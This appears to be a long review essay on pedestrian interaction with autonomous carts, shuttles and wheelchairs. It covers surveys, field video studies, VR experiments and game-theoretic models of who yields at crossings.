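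The walkers in Bordeaux kept their speed and curved around anyone slightly off to one side. Participants apparently wanted a golf cart to change speed instead, at least when its path crossed theirs at a right angle, which makes sense because a cart is heavy and can't sidestep.

How the vehicle changes course probably matters too. Harada, Yoshitake and Shino (2024), in *Pedestrian’s Avoidance Behavior Characteristics Against Autonomous Personal Mobility Vehicles for Smooth Avoidance*, found that how fast the vehicle turned affected both how far pedestrians moved aside and how well they tolerated it. The Waterloo survey had only one option for "adjusting path", so a gentle early curve and a sudden swerve would have received the same rating.

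The five norms don't include following the people ahead, although both groups wanted the cart to do this in two-way traffic and the paper's conclusion is that the cart shouldn't disturb the flow. Following is the closest thing in the survey to a pure walking convention, since it is how people form lanes when two streams meet. It is also hard to reconcile with the second norm, because a cart that has joined a stream of walkers is not on a separate path. Perhaps the cart should follow when there is no room and keep apart when there is, but participants weren't asked to rank the two.

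### Do people really expect traffic rules?

The paper's main finding is that people expected the cart to follow common traffic rules around groups, even though the place had none. The best evidence is which side they wanted it to overtake on. Participants had no clear preference when one person overtakes another, but those in the pedestrian role wanted the cart to pass a one-way crowd on the left, usually explaining that faster traffic belongs there. Golchoubian and colleagues suggest that people met an unfamiliar situation and borrowed from the nearest familiar one, the road, in which case "human-like" behavior for the cart would mean acting like a driver.

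That reading is plausible for the corridor. It is harder to extend to the rest of the survey.

Even in the corridor, participants mentioned the two traffic rules, "keep right" and "overtake on the left", a total of 44 times, so at most 38% of them cited the traffic code. The others gave different reasons, such as disliking having the cart in the middle, or none that the paper lists. Those who cited the code disagreed about which side the cart should take. On a road, the two rules are compatible because drivers keep right until they need to overtake. In a corridor without lanes, participants who saw the cart as ordinary traffic chose the right, while those who saw it as overtaking chose the left. A designer who said that the cart "follows traffic rules" would therefore still need to specify which rule applied.

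Pedestrians who moved right to let the cart pass mentioned sparing the people on their left more often (14 times) than the traffic rule about faster vehicles (five times). Courtesy and the rule both favored moving right, so nobody had to choose between them.

None of the survey's sketches had a traffic rule and a social convention that required different things. In the United States and Canada, drivers keep right, and walkers mostly do too. Pedestrians also have a convention similar to "faster on the left", since people on many North American escalators stand on the right and walk up on the left. Someone who picked the left for the cart could have learned it from either the rule or the convention, and then named the traffic rule because the convention has no name.

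The drawings may have encouraged participants to think of road rules, because a corridor seen from above, with a vehicle and arrows for directions, looks a lot like a diagram in a driving manual. Golchoubian and colleagues concede that participants may not have imagined a truly unstructured place. The pandemic had ruled out tests with a real cart, and the sketches conveyed little about its size, speed or design. The researchers also note that the answers may apply only to countries with right-hand traffic, and that they didn't compare the autonomous cart with one driven by a person. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether participants were reacting to the automation or just to a golf cart.

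A better test would use a scene where the traffic rule and the walkers' convention conflict. A sketch could show two people talking on the left of the corridor, three metres apart, with a narrower but empty gap on the right. Overtaking on the left would take the cart between them, while the walkers' convention would send it to the right. If most participants still chose the left, the headline claim would have much stronger support.

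For now, the survey supports only the claim that, in countries where traffic keeps right, people who imagine walking in a one-way crowd would like a faster cart to pass on the left. Many of them refer to road traffic when they explain why. In nearly all other situations, they wanted the cart to slow down, stop, signal or stay behind.

### What passengers feel in a crowd

The Waterloo passengers were imagining a ride, whereas researchers in Tokyo simulated one. For *Passenger's Comfort Recognition during Autonomous Navigation of Personal Mobility Vehicles* (2022), Isono, Yoshitake and Shino put ten men in their twenties on a stationary mobility scooter with a virtual-reality headset. The men travelled down a virtual mall aisle six metres wide while 30 pedestrians came towards them. In each of 16 scenes, they moved a lever to show how uncomfortable they felt.

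At least two of the ten passengers were uncomfortable at once in 46 stretches. In 41 of these, a pedestrian was inside the passenger's personal space, which the researchers drew as an oval reaching 5.62 metres ahead and 0.8 metres to each side. Passengers felt worse the further the pedestrian intruded and the longer the intrusion lasted.

A vehicle can't avoid all such intrusions. The aisle held about one person per eight square metres, which is not especially dense for a terminal, and the oval also covers about eight square metres. If people were spread evenly, somebody would be inside it nearly all the time. A crowd can therefore make the norm "Keep the cart's path separate" impossible to follow, and passengers' comfort then depends on how the vehicle responds to the people it can't avoid.

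Isono and colleagues found that some stretches were more uncomfortable than the intrusion alone would predict. In these, the scooter had room to steer around the pedestrian but didn't. They looked for stretches where the scooter had taken no avoiding action for more than 3.35 seconds and could have steered clear for more than 0.7 seconds of that time. This picked out six of the seven worst cases, with one false alarm. They chose the thresholds to fit the same 25 stretches, so other passengers would probably produce different ones. But the pattern is believable, since people mind a close pass more when the vehicle had room to avoid it.

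This is consistent with the Waterloo preference for braking over swerving, because slowing down also counted as avoiding action in Tokyo. Passengers disliked a vehicle that neither slowed down nor swerved.

A follow-up, *Autonomous Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles Considering Passenger Tolerance to Approaching Pedestrians* (2024), put 11 new participants on a scooter that held its course at 1.1 metres per second while a pedestrian came close on a curved path. Passengers minded less if the pedestrian seemed likely to leave a wider gap or walked a straighter path. In the earlier recordings, where the scooter dodged, sharper turns relative to the scooter instead made passengers more tolerant. The researchers explain both results by suggesting that passengers relax once they can see that there will be no collision. This could be because the pedestrian is walking in a predictable line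 or because the scooter is clearly getting out of the way, so legible movement would matter to passengers as well as to people outside.

Nearly all of these participants were young and healthy, unlike most people who need a ride to the gate. For *Design Requirements And Challenges For Intelligent Power Wheelchair Use in Crowds*, Zhang, Eberle and colleagues (2021) spoke to 15 people who had used wheelchairs for 24 years on average, and showed them a picture of a prototype smart wheelchair and a video of a simulated one in crowds.

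All 15 wheelchair users had collided with people in crowds. Seven said the main reason was that pedestrians don't notice wheelchairs. Five used their voice to warn people, and three drove faster so that people would see them, though many admitted that these weren't ideal solutions. Most wanted a smart wheelchair to predict where people would walk and disturb them as little as possible, but a few deliberately caused some disturbance in busy places to make their presence known. Participants in the Waterloo survey, by contrast, felt less safe when the cart asked for a way through. The wheelchair users may have better reasons for their view, because they have spent years moving through places like railway stations, while the survey participants were looking at a sketch.

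One of the 15 participants doubted that a machine could predict pedestrians well enough, and thought it made more sense to "simply follow someone". Zhang and colleagues recommend this as a starting point. It matches what the passengers in Waterloo said, and has the same drawback for the person in front. Another participant thought that a chair that overrides its user should do no more than a competent able-bodied person would. "Human-like" here means behaving like a fairly cautious pedestrian.

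Five participants preferred more automation in crowds than elsewhere. One explained that a chair with shared control, where the user and the software both steer, would probably keep stopping. One participant worried that if the chair did something rude, other people would think its user had meant it. This may help explain why the Waterloo passengers disliked the cart's request for a way through more than pedestrians did, since the passengers were sitting in the cart when it made the request.

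### Tests with real vehicles

Some of this embarrassment also appeared in a study with a real vehicle. In *Is Silent eHMI Enough?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) had 24 people ride an autonomous WHILL wheelchair around a 150-metre indoor route in Japan, at no more than about walking pace. On each of three rounds, the chair met four actors at blind corners. Both the chair and the actor stopped, a message from the chair invited the actor to go first, the actor declined, and the chair drove on after a message of thanks. An experimenter walking behind triggered the messages. On one round, they appeared only as text and cartoon eyes on a display facing the actor. On the other two, the chair also spoke, using a neutral voice on one round and an effusive voice on the other.

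Passengers found the silent version awkward, because the chair was communicating with someone in front of them and they couldn't tell what was going on. They rated the neutral voice better for practical qualities such as clarity, and the effusive one better for enjoyment. So the Waterloo norm about signalling has to cover passengers as well as pedestrians, and a display that faces only outwards isn't enough. The experiment doesn't show who should go first, because the actors always insisted on letting the chair go.

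*Learning to Tune Like an Expert* (2025) reports a user study in which both pedestrians and riders rated an autonomous wheelchair. The two groups ranked three steering programs in the same order for safety, but their ratings of route choice differed. The paper suggests this is because experts had tuned the software mainly from the rider's point of view. If so, a cart that satisfies its passengers may still annoy the people it passes, and an operator who surveys only passengers won't find out.

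None of these experiments tested which side a cart should take or whether it should follow a crowd. The University of Waterloo has the equipment to do so. Its *Autonomous Vehicles* page describes a self-driving golf cart that the team uses to test navigation software for places like airports and malls. But *Human-aware Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Pedestrian-rich Unstructured Environments*, the Waterloo thesis that built the survey's norms into such software, reports results from simulation. No trial of the five norms with a real cart and real pedestrians seems to have been published. Even a small trial, with a cart that followed people at two or three different distances, would show whether people are uneasy about being followed by a real cart, as they were about one in a sketch.

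## What do pedestrians do when a vehicle moves among them?

Researchers have filmed pedestrians around a small electric car on a university campus in Sydney and around self-driving shuttles in La Rochelle, Trikala and Sion. These vehicles are similar to the Waterloo cart, which nobody has filmed among pedestrians. The Sydney car looks much like a golf cart. A person drove it, so any "human-like" movement resembled a driver's rather than a walker's.

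### A year of drives on a Sydney campus

*Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (Wang, Worrall and Hespanhol, 2022) uses about 5.6 hours of video from 52 drives between March 2018 and April 2019. The video covers only the two pedestrian areas and the underground car park on the route. The driver kept to about 7.6 km/h, slowed or steered to leave people room, hardly used the horn, and stopped only when somebody blocked the way.

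The researchers coded 304 interactions, or nearly one a minute. In 42% of them, the most common reaction, people took a long or repeated look at the vehicle. In 36% people changed their path, in 13% people standing nearby made way, and in 7% people stopped to let the vehicle go first. So those who moved for the vehicle mostly curved around it and kept walking, as the volunteers in the Bordeaux corridor did when another person was slightly off to one side. Gestures were rare. Three people nodded, three apologised, and two waved the vehicle ahead.

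The coders recorded an interaction only if somebody reacted, so these percentages leave out people who walked past without a glance. If three people ignored the vehicle for every one who reacted, the share of all pedestrians who changed their path would be 9%, not 36%. The coders also didn't count how often the driver slowed or steered, so these figures don't show whether the driver or the pedestrians adjusted more.

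People in groups usually moved together to the same side, and someone left their companions to get out of the way in only two interactions. In 25 interactions, one person warned the others that the vehicle was coming. Groups also moved aside more often than their numbers would predict (27 times, against about 15 expected), while people on their own were more likely to stop and wait. This may be partly because groups stand around talking more than single people do. But the findings suggest that when a cart is behind four people walking abreast, often only one of them needs to notice it for the group to move.

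### People who don't know the vehicle is there

The longest delay in the Sydney footage happened because people didn't notice a vehicle, not because of who had priority. A wheelchair user and two helpers were standing in the narrow entrance to one of the pedestrian areas while the vehicle waited two and a half minutes to get through. An elderly woman passing by then noticed, spoke to the three people, and guided them out of the entrance. She watched the vehicle go through, and smiled and nodded at the driver.

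On another drive, three people with their backs to the vehicle blocked a narrow path. The driver rolled slowly forward and waited, and they noticed after thirty seconds. In a third case, six people were playing with a ball in front of the vehicle. One of them signalled to the others to stop, got them to clear a path and waved the driver through.

All these people moved as soon as they noticed the vehicle. A priority rule would have made no difference at the entrance, because the three people didn't know the vehicle was there. A sound probably would have alerted them, but the driver was trying not to disturb anyone. Wang and colleagues suggest a quiet artificial motor sound for such places, since a horn would spoil the atmosphere that brings people there.

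Noticing the vehicle late is also unpleasant for the pedestrian. In 29 interactions people were looking at their phones, and most of them then changed course abruptly. One man walking ahead of the vehicle turned round, found it close behind him and jumped out of the way. Participants in the Waterloo survey worried about this kind of encounter.

### How people respond to braking and steering

It is hard to tell what people in the Sydney footage were reacting to, because the driver didn't vary the vehicle's behaviour in any planned way. Li, Feng and Krueger (2026) controlled the vehicle's behaviour in virtual reality for *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*. Fifty-one people, mostly university students, walked across a virtual shopping street in Delft that had no signs or markings. A shuttle came towards them at 15 km/h from about 17 metres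 away. It either kept its speed or started braking at 12 metres. In some trials a second shuttle followed three or five seconds behind the first.

When the shuttle braked, people crossed ahead of it in 261 of 266 trials. When it kept its speed, they let it pass in 189 trials and crossed ahead of it in the other 82, or 30%. They had about four seconds to cross and could not be hurt in virtual reality, so the share would probably be lower with a real shuttle.

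People who let the first of two shuttles pass then judged whether the gap before the second was long enough to cross. They crossed in 32 of 58 trials when the gap was five seconds, but in only two of 57 when it was three seconds. Although the street had no traffic rules, most people treated a shuttle that didn't slow down as they would a car.

Pedestrians did not fully trust even the shuttle that braked. They kept checking that it was giving way as they crossed, looking at it for 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 3.3 seconds for the shuttle that kept going.

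In half of the conditions, the shuttle also had an external display that showed a green pedestrian symbol if the shuttle was going to stop and a red one if it wasn't. People waited 5.5 seconds on average with or without the display. Li and colleagues think the braking was clear enough by itself, which fits the earlier evidence that movement is the more reliable signal. But their averages combine the green and red trials. If green made people go sooner and red made them wait longer, the two effects would partly cancel out, so the equal averages are weak evidence that displays are useless.

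The participants' eye movements helped a little in predicting where they would walk. A computer model given only a person's recent movement and distance from the shuttles predicted their position two seconds later with an average error of 24 centimetres. Adding gaze direction and details of the encounter reduced the error to 22 centimetres. Gaze by itself helped most when the shuttle came from behind and to one side, where people had to turn to see it. A two-centimetre improvement hardly matters for a vehicle. Knowing that someone hasn't looked round at all might matter more, but the researchers didn't test that.

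People sometimes give way even when they would have got there first. In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?* (2016), participants gave way to a robot crossing their path in 58% of 243 trials. In half of those cases, they had been on course to pass ahead of the robot but changed their movement to let it go first. No participant changed from passing behind the robot to passing ahead of it. Under a rule of "whoever arrives first goes first", the participants who had been on course to pass ahead would have been entitled to keep walking.

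Wheelchairs usually meet people in the same corridor, where both can steer. Since the pedestrian's reaction depends partly on how fast the wheelchair turns, Harada and colleagues conclude that a wheelchair that controls its rate of turn could get past people in less space. The room that pedestrians leave therefore depends partly on the steering program, so an airport that measured it with one program couldn't assume it would be the same with another.

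With larger fleets, someone who steps out of the way of one wheelchair may step in front of the next. Iwata, Kagaya and colleagues (2026), in *A Study on the Avoidance Behavior of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles and Crowds*, have started to examine how crowds avoid several vehicles at once. Changi's fleet of wheelchairs will presumably provide evidence on this too.

### Backs to the wall in Sion

In Sion, a Swiss town of about 35,000 people, a shuttle drove itself through the streets at up to 20 km/h, with an operator on board, as the law required. Some streets in the old centre are too narrow for the shuttle and a pedestrian to pass each other easily. The narrowest on the route is 2.40 metres wide and the shuttle is 2.11 metres wide, which leaves about 15 centimetres on each side.

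Mlynář, Eden and Evéquoz (2023), in *Stopping Aside*, used conversation analysis to study how people dealt with a vehicle moving among them, going through recordings moment by moment to see how each person's action responded to the one before. In eight hours of video from 2016 and 2017, they found 35 cases of what they call "stopping aside". They analysed the 18 in which the operator acknowledged the pedestrian, or the pedestrian visibly stopped or resumed walking.

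Pedestrians slow down, move to the edge of the street, turn to face the shuttle's path, watch it go by and walk on. The narrowest street has no room for this, so people wait at the end until the shuttle has come out. Where the street is slightly wider, they stand with their backs to the wall. People do the same when parked vehicles or restaurant tables narrow a street for a few hours.

Groups managed this quickly. A family of six was lined up along a wall seven and a half seconds after coming into view. One boy jokingly pressed himself flat against it, which amused the passengers. In another recording, a woman was walking down the middle of the narrowest street with the shuttle behind her. As she came out of the street, she saw a man stop at the corner and stand still. She looked back, and seems to have noticed the shuttle only then.

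It can be hard to say who yielded. In one case, a man coming towards the shuttle turned his back to the wall to let it pass. A second later the shuttle stopped, because its software was set to stop for any unexpected obstacle. The operator nodded, and the man walked on past the shuttle. Mlynář and colleagues observe that pedestrians routinely treated such stops as the shuttle giving way to them, although the software did not model courtesy.

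The researchers collected cases in which pedestrians in Sion gave way, so the cases don't show how often this happened. They do show that where a pedestrian and a vehicle can't both go at once, people can settle who goes first within seconds, without a sign and mostly without a gesture until the end. The pedestrians might have done the same for any small bus. Mlynář and colleagues point out that people stepped aside for vehicles long before self-driving, and nothing on the outside of the shuttle showed that it was driving itself.

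### Who says thank you?

When pedestrians stood aside, as people normally do in a narrow street, the operator usually still thanked them with a nod, a raised hand or a wave and a smile. Mlynář and colleagues ask who will thank pedestrians when nobody is on board, and who gets the thanks when the vehicle yields.

Pedestrians could tell from the nod that somebody had seen them. The man with his back to the wall may also have taken it to mean that he could go. An external display could perhaps convey both messages, although studies of displays so far suggest that people may not always read it correctly.

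Appreciation is harder to replace. Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm partly because they believe others think they should, and a wave from the operator is a small sign that others do. Without a wave, a person who had stood against a wall to let the shuttle pass might feel slightly foolish and be less willing to do it again. Or people might not care, since they also step aside for delivery vans whose drivers look straight ahead. None of these studies compared the same vehicle with and without thanks. Researchers could easily do this in a small town where the same people meet the shuttle every week. The operator could wave on some days and not on others, and the researchers could count how often people made way a month later.

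The wheelchair that Liu and colleagues tested played recorded thanks, but their results concern only its passengers. A passenger may be able to nod in thanks, but nobody can do so when the wheelchair is driving back empty to collect the next traveller.

### Crossings and shared streets in two cities

CityMobil2, a project funded by the European Commission, ran small shuttles without steering wheels in several European cities. *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* (Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2019) analysed nearly 11 hours of video from La Rochelle in France and about 12.5 hours from Trikala in Greece. The shuttles averaged 7 to 14 km/h in both cities.

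Most of the route in La Rochelle was a wide shared space, while in Trikala the shuttle mostly had its own marked lane. The Trikala shuttle also had priority at every junction and did not have to obey the traffic lights.

The coders counted an interaction when somebody entered the shuttle's path within about five metres, or stopped or changed direction because of it. Unlike the Sydney data, these counts include people who walked in front of the shuttle and took no notice of it. The table covers only pedestrians and leaves out five cases in which someone deliberately tested the shuttle.

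| What the pedestrian did | La Rochelle | Trikala |
|---|---|---|
| Passed alongside the shuttle | 100 (54%) | 27 (17%) |
| Crossed in front of it | 49 (26%) | 94 (58%) |
| Changed path | 23 (12%) | 23 (14%) |
| Stopped to let it go first | 13 (7%) | 17 (11%) |

In La Rochelle, people could adjust their route from a distance to avoid crossing right in front of the shuttle. In Trikala, the lane ran between the shops and the rest of the street, so people had to cross it to reach the other side. The cities also differ in other ways, so the layout may not explain the whole difference in behavior. But behavior also varied with the layout within each city. Where the route was narrow, people, especially cyclists, moved alongside the shuttle more often and crossed in front of it less.

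Marked crossings had a mixed effect. At Trikala's zebra crossings, people walked or rode in front of the shuttle 22 times, more than expected if the type of street made no difference. They also stopped for it nine times, three times the expected number, although people on foot had priority there. Madigan and colleagues suggest that people weren't sure whether the shuttle would obey the rules of the road, which was a reasonable doubt because it didn't have to obey the traffic lights in Trikala.

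The coders also noted 14 near-misses. The paper reports roughly one for every three hours of driving, but 14 in 23 hours is one every hour and 40 minutes. Five of the 14 happened at two pedestrian crossings in Trikala. At one crossing, the shuttle didn't appear to stop completely, and the people crossing evidently thought they had right of way. In one case an older man had to run to get across.

More people cross at crossings, so some clustering there is expected, and five is a small number. Still, this is the clearest case in the field studies of a traffic rule affecting what happened. The trial's organisers had given the shuttle special rights, but the road markings pedestrians saw indicated otherwise.

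The near-misses in La Rochelle looked more like the Sydney cases. Groups near the seafront cafés had their backs to the shuttle or were slow to move, and a woman with a pram took longer than the others to get out of the way.

Some groups gave way more often than others. In La Rochelle, people over 55 accounted for five of the 14 stops by people whose age the coders could estimate, when one or two would be expected. In Trikala, women stopped for the shuttle 10 times, when six would be expected. These numbers are small, and the researchers ran many comparisons, so a few of the differences could be due to chance. But the pattern is plausible, and operators should probably look for it, because the burden of stepping aside for a shuttle may fall mainly on the most cautious people.

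### The priority people claim

As part of the same project, Merat, Louw and colleagues asked 664 people in La Rochelle, Lausanne and Trikala who they thought should go first (*What externally presented information do VRUs require*). The respondents, who had all ridden in a shuttle at least once, saw two edited photographs of a street with a shuttle on it, one with a marked lane and one without.

Without the lane, most people in all three cities said that they, as pedestrians or cyclists, had priority. With the lane, many more gave priority to the shuttle, though people in Trikala were divided. People also felt safer with the lane. They considered it important to know whether the vehicle was stopping or turning and whether it had detected them. The operator in Sion conveyed this to people with a nod.

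Pedestrians in the La Rochelle video mostly did not insist on this priority. About a quarter crossed in front of the shuttle, about a fifth changed their path or stopped, and more than half passed alongside, where nobody had to give way. On the Sydney campus, people moved or stopped for the vehicle in 170 of the 304 interactions. Nobody asked them about priority, but in the virtual Sydney study by Yue and colleagues, eight of the 18 participants said pedestrians had priority.

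A person can hold both positions. Priority determines who goes first when a pedestrian and a shuttle can't both proceed, and people who see the shuttle early enough can avoid that situation by stepping aside. A pedestrian who has priority can also let the shuttle pass as a courtesy, since this takes only a second or two.

Fear would also make pedestrians give way. Someone at a zebra crossing who doubts that the shuttle will stop has a good reason to wait, whoever has priority. On video, a polite pedestrian looks much like a frightened one, and the answers people gave Golchoubian and colleagues suggest that both make way. Researchers could tell them apart by asking people just after an encounter why they had waited, which none of the field studies did.

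The questionnaire and the videos also cover different people. Everyone who answered the questionnaire had chosen to ride in a shuttle, while the cameras recorded whoever was in the street. People who disliked the vehicles may have avoided them and so be missing from both groups. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which residents of Sion reported staying away from the shuttle.

### Are people following rules?

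In most of these encounters, pedestrians and vehicles adjusted to each other, and neither seems to have followed set rules. The Sydney driver steered around people who were already moving out of the way. The man in Sion made room for a shuttle that then stopped for him. This is somewhat encouraging for designers who favour conventions, since people made these adjustments day after day without any published rule for the place.

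But a person who steps aside for a vehicle may be following a habit from the road, where pedestrians learn as children to get out of the way of cars. The participants in the virtual Delft waited for a gap in the traffic, which is also a road habit. Watching people make way therefore doesn't show whether they are following a convention among walkers or applying a traffic rule indoors. The side on which people pass a vehicle would be better evidence, at least in a country where walkers and drivers keep to different sides. Madigan and colleagues recorded whether people passed the shuttle on the left or the right, but merged the categories for their analysis because some were rare. Their footage couldn't have distinguished the two explanations anyway, since drivers in both France and Greece keep right and walkers there probably do too.

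The Trikala crossings suggest that rules matter most where people can see them. Pedestrians expect vehicles to stop at a painted crossing, so one that doesn't stop is more dangerous than one that moves unpredictably across an open square, where people already leave it room. An airport that paints a crossing on its concourse should therefore make its carts stop there every time.

All of the field studies had someone on board the vehicle. The Sydney vehicle had a driver, and the shuttles in Sion had operators who watched the street, thanked people and took over when the software got stuck. In one recorded case in Sion, the operator had to steer past a parked shuttle by hand. Some of the smooth adjustment in the videos was therefore between pedestrians and the person on board.

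The vehicles were slow as well. At 7.6 km/h, the Sydney car took nearly five seconds to cover ten metres. At its top speed, the golf cart in the Waterloo survey would take less than two and a half seconds, so a pedestrian who looked up late from a phone would have half as long to get out of its way.

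## Will a vehicle that always gives way ever get through?

The vehicles in Sydney and Sion got through largely because people made way for them. A cautious airport might prefer a cart that always lets people go first. In a dense stream of people, such a cart may never find a gap, even if nobody means to hold it up. Once people learn that it always stops, they may also start walking in front of it on purpose. In this section, "human-like" means like a human driver, who will often creep forward on a crowded shopping street until people move.

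### Waiting for a gap

Suppose a cart three metres long has to cross a stream of people two metres wide. At 1.25 metres per second it needs four seconds to get clear, so it has to wait for a moment when nobody will reach its path for four seconds. Traffic engineers have a standard formula for the average wait:

mean wait = (e^(qT) − qT − 1) / q

Here q is the number of people who arrive per second and T is the gap the cart needs, in seconds. If people arrive at random, the chance that any one gap is longer than T is e^(−qT). With one person per second and a four-second gap, that chance is 1.8%, so the cart has to let about 54 shorter gaps go by. These average a little under a second each, so the cart waits about 50 seconds.

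The cart's average wait is about nine seconds when half a person passes per second, but 25 minutes when two people pass per second. The wait rises this steeply because a busier stream has more gaps, but hardly any are long enough for the cart to cross. A smaller vehicle, such as a powered wheelchair one metre long, could cross the busier stream in 2.4 seconds and would therefore wait only about a minute.

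The formula assumes that people arrive independently and ignore the vehicle, but people in real crowds do neither. Families and tour groups walk together, which leaves longer gaps between them. If a flow of one person per second consisted entirely of couples, one couple would arrive every two seconds, and the average wait would fall from 50 seconds to nine. People also make way for the vehicle. If each person independently has an even chance of making way, only half the flow still blocks the cart.

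| People per second | Nobody makes way | Half make way | Three-quarters make way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 seconds | 3 seconds | 1 second |
| 1 | 50 seconds | 9 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 25 minutes | 50 seconds | 9 seconds |

So a cart needs help from most people, but it can put up with quite a few who keep walking.

A stationary cart gives people no reason to help it cross. In the virtual street in Delft, nearly everyone crossed ahead of a shuttle that braked. Travellers who see a cart waiting at the edge of their stream will probably conclude, correctly, that it is letting them pass. A cart that waits for a clear gap therefore discourages the cooperation that would get it across. Roboticists call this kind of stall the freezing robot problem, which also affects planning software that doesn't account for how people cooperate.

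### The game of chicken

Exploitation, by contrast, requires people to understand how the vehicle behaves. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, compares a crossing to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. Pedestrians usually give way to cars even when pedestrians have priority, because a collision would injure them far more than the driver, and the driver might be drunk or distracted. If they can rely on an autonomous vehicle to avoid these lapses and obey the law, they can cross whenever it has room to brake.

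The pedestrian's side of this game fits in a small table. Suppose that waiting costs five points and being hit costs 10,000.

| | Vehicle stops | Vehicle drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian steps out** | 0 | −10,000 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −5 | −5 |

A pedestrian does better to step out when the chance of being hit, multiplied by the harm, is less than the loss from waiting. With these numbers, the threshold is a chance of 5 ÷ 10,000, or one in 2,000. A pedestrian who thinks that one driver in a thousand isn't looking will therefore wait, but will step out in front of a vehicle they think fails to stop once in a million times.

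The point values are invented, and the threshold depends on them. A similar example with different values, from an experiment described below, gives a threshold of about one in 500. The pedestrian's decision depends on the perceived risk, which may be far from the true risk. At the zebra crossings in Trikala, some people stopped for a shuttle, apparently because they weren't sure it would stop for them.

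Millard-Ball predicts that autonomous vehicles will be slow in dense city centres, and that pedestrians will gain from acting unpredictably, since stepping off the kerb may make a vehicle brake. Cities could respond with fences and stricter jaywalking enforcement, or they could give the streets to pedestrians and keep vehicles at the edge. An airport faces a smaller version of this choice when it decides whether to allow carts in its busiest corridors.

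### The credible threat

Charles Fox, who studies autonomous vehicles, argues from the same game that a vehicle certain to stop will lose every encounter, so there must be some small chance that it won't stop.

The argument rests on Sequential Chicken, a model introduced in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018). A vehicle and a pedestrian approach the same point at right angles, each along a row of squares. On each turn, both simultaneously choose whether to move one square or two. They lose time with each turn, and a crash is a much greater loss. The paper solves the game backwards, starting from the squares next to the crossing point, where the result of each pair of choices is obvious.

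A one-turn version of the model shows where the risk comes from. In this example, the vehicle and the pedestrian each lose five points by waiting and 10,000 in a crash, and nothing distinguishes them. Each does best by going if the other waits and waiting if the other goes. The only solution that treats them alike is for each to go with a probability of one in 2,000, which makes going and waiting equally good for the other. Both then go, and crash, in one encounter in four million. In nearly all the others, both wait and have to try again, which is why the full model has many turns.

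So the threat could work even if the vehicle rarely carried it out. But the model leaves out most of what people do to avoid a collision. Neither side in it can stop completely, steer around the other or signal, whereas a cart in a concourse can stop, turn, flash its lights and play a chime. Fox and colleagues state that the result holds when a vehicle's position is the only sign of what it will do, and suggest that other signals and controls could reduce the chance of a crash.

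The experiments on the model show mainly how hard it is to measure how strongly people want to avoid a collision. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) reviews several of them. When pairs of people walked towards a shared crossing point in a laboratory, only 11% of their moves departed from the model's best strategy. But the model fitted their moves best when a collision was treated as no worse than losing about three seconds. Taken literally, this means they would have accepted a one-in-three chance of a crash to save one second. The researchers think that participants felt safe and treated the task as a competition. In virtual reality, when a vehicle was approaching, people behaved as if saving time could never justify a collision.

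*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports that the Sequential Chicken model can also explain how people behaved towards a physical autonomous vehicle in a controlled experiment. This supports the model as a description of pedestrians, but it is much weaker evidence that a vehicle has to pose a risk of injury, because a model can describe how people trade time against danger without showing that the danger is necessary.

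### Smaller penalties

Camara and Fox themselves call a vehicle that deliberately causes occasional crashes undesirable and unethical. They propose replacing the rare crash with a milder penalty that the vehicle imposes more often. They prefer to have the vehicle enter the pedestrian's personal space, so that blocking the vehicle becomes unpleasant.

A penalty can deter pedestrians from stepping out only if it is worse than waiting. If waiting loses them five points, an unpleasant moment that loses them ten must follow more than half the time to deter them. One that loses them four would never deter them, even if it were certain. Someone late for a flight loses more by waiting, so they would ignore larger penalties too.

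*Game theoretic interactions between pedestrians and autonomous vehicles* (Soni, 2024), a University of Lincoln thesis, presents the first real-world demonstration of this approach with a vehicle and human subjects. Some people in the Waterloo survey would have stepped aside for a cart out of unease, so discomfort can probably clear a path. The same answers show that it frightens people who never meant to block the cart as much as those who did.

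### Jaywalking in virtual reality

One study has tested fairly directly the prediction that people will exploit a vehicle that always stops. In *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022) asked 36 people, aged 25 on average, to deliver pizzas across a virtual street twelve metres wide. Traffic came in two waves, with a gap of about three seconds between them. Participants could cross in the gap, stepping out in front of the next vehicle, or wait until the second wave had passed.

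That next vehicle was either automated or human-driven. The researchers told participants that automated vehicles would always yield, and the vehicles always did. Participants could ask a human driver to stop by making a gesture and pressing a button, which worked half the time. A delivery earned one point, or two if it was quick enough. In the urgent trials, participants could earn the second point only by crossing in the gap.

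The participant was sometimes alone at the kerb. In other trials, a mother waited with a child, another person walked out and stopped the traffic, or a police officer was present. The officer caught participants who obstructed the traffic in half of the trials, and they got nothing for that delivery.

The researchers analysed 860 crossings, then a subset of 524 in which stepping out was about equally safe in front of either kind of vehicle, because the human driver could be stopped. The table gives their estimates of how likely people were to cross early.

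| Condition | All trials | Equal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicle | 73% | 71% |
| Human-driven vehicle | 26% | 72% |
| Urgent delivery | 49% | 78% |
| No urgency | 35% | 66% |
| Alone at the kerb | 38% | 81% |
| Mother and child waiting | 39% | 73% |
| Someone already crossing | 74% | 100% |
| Police officer present | 16% | 36% |

People were nearly three times more likely to step out in front of an automated vehicle than a human-driven one, but the difference disappeared when the risk was equal. They seem to have been exploiting the certainty that the vehicle would stop, and to have cared little whether a person was driving. If so, an airport would have the same problem with a human cart driver known to stop for everybody.

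The police officer's presence cut early crossing by more than half, even though the penalty was uncertain and only a point or two. Fear of injury is therefore not the only thing that can deter people. The mother and child made no clear difference overall, but in the equal-risk trials their presence reduced crossing in front of human drivers by 19 percentage points and left crossing in front of automated vehicles unchanged. Perhaps people feel that cutting off a machine sets a less bad example for a child, but this was the only significant interaction among several the researchers tested, so it may be due to chance.

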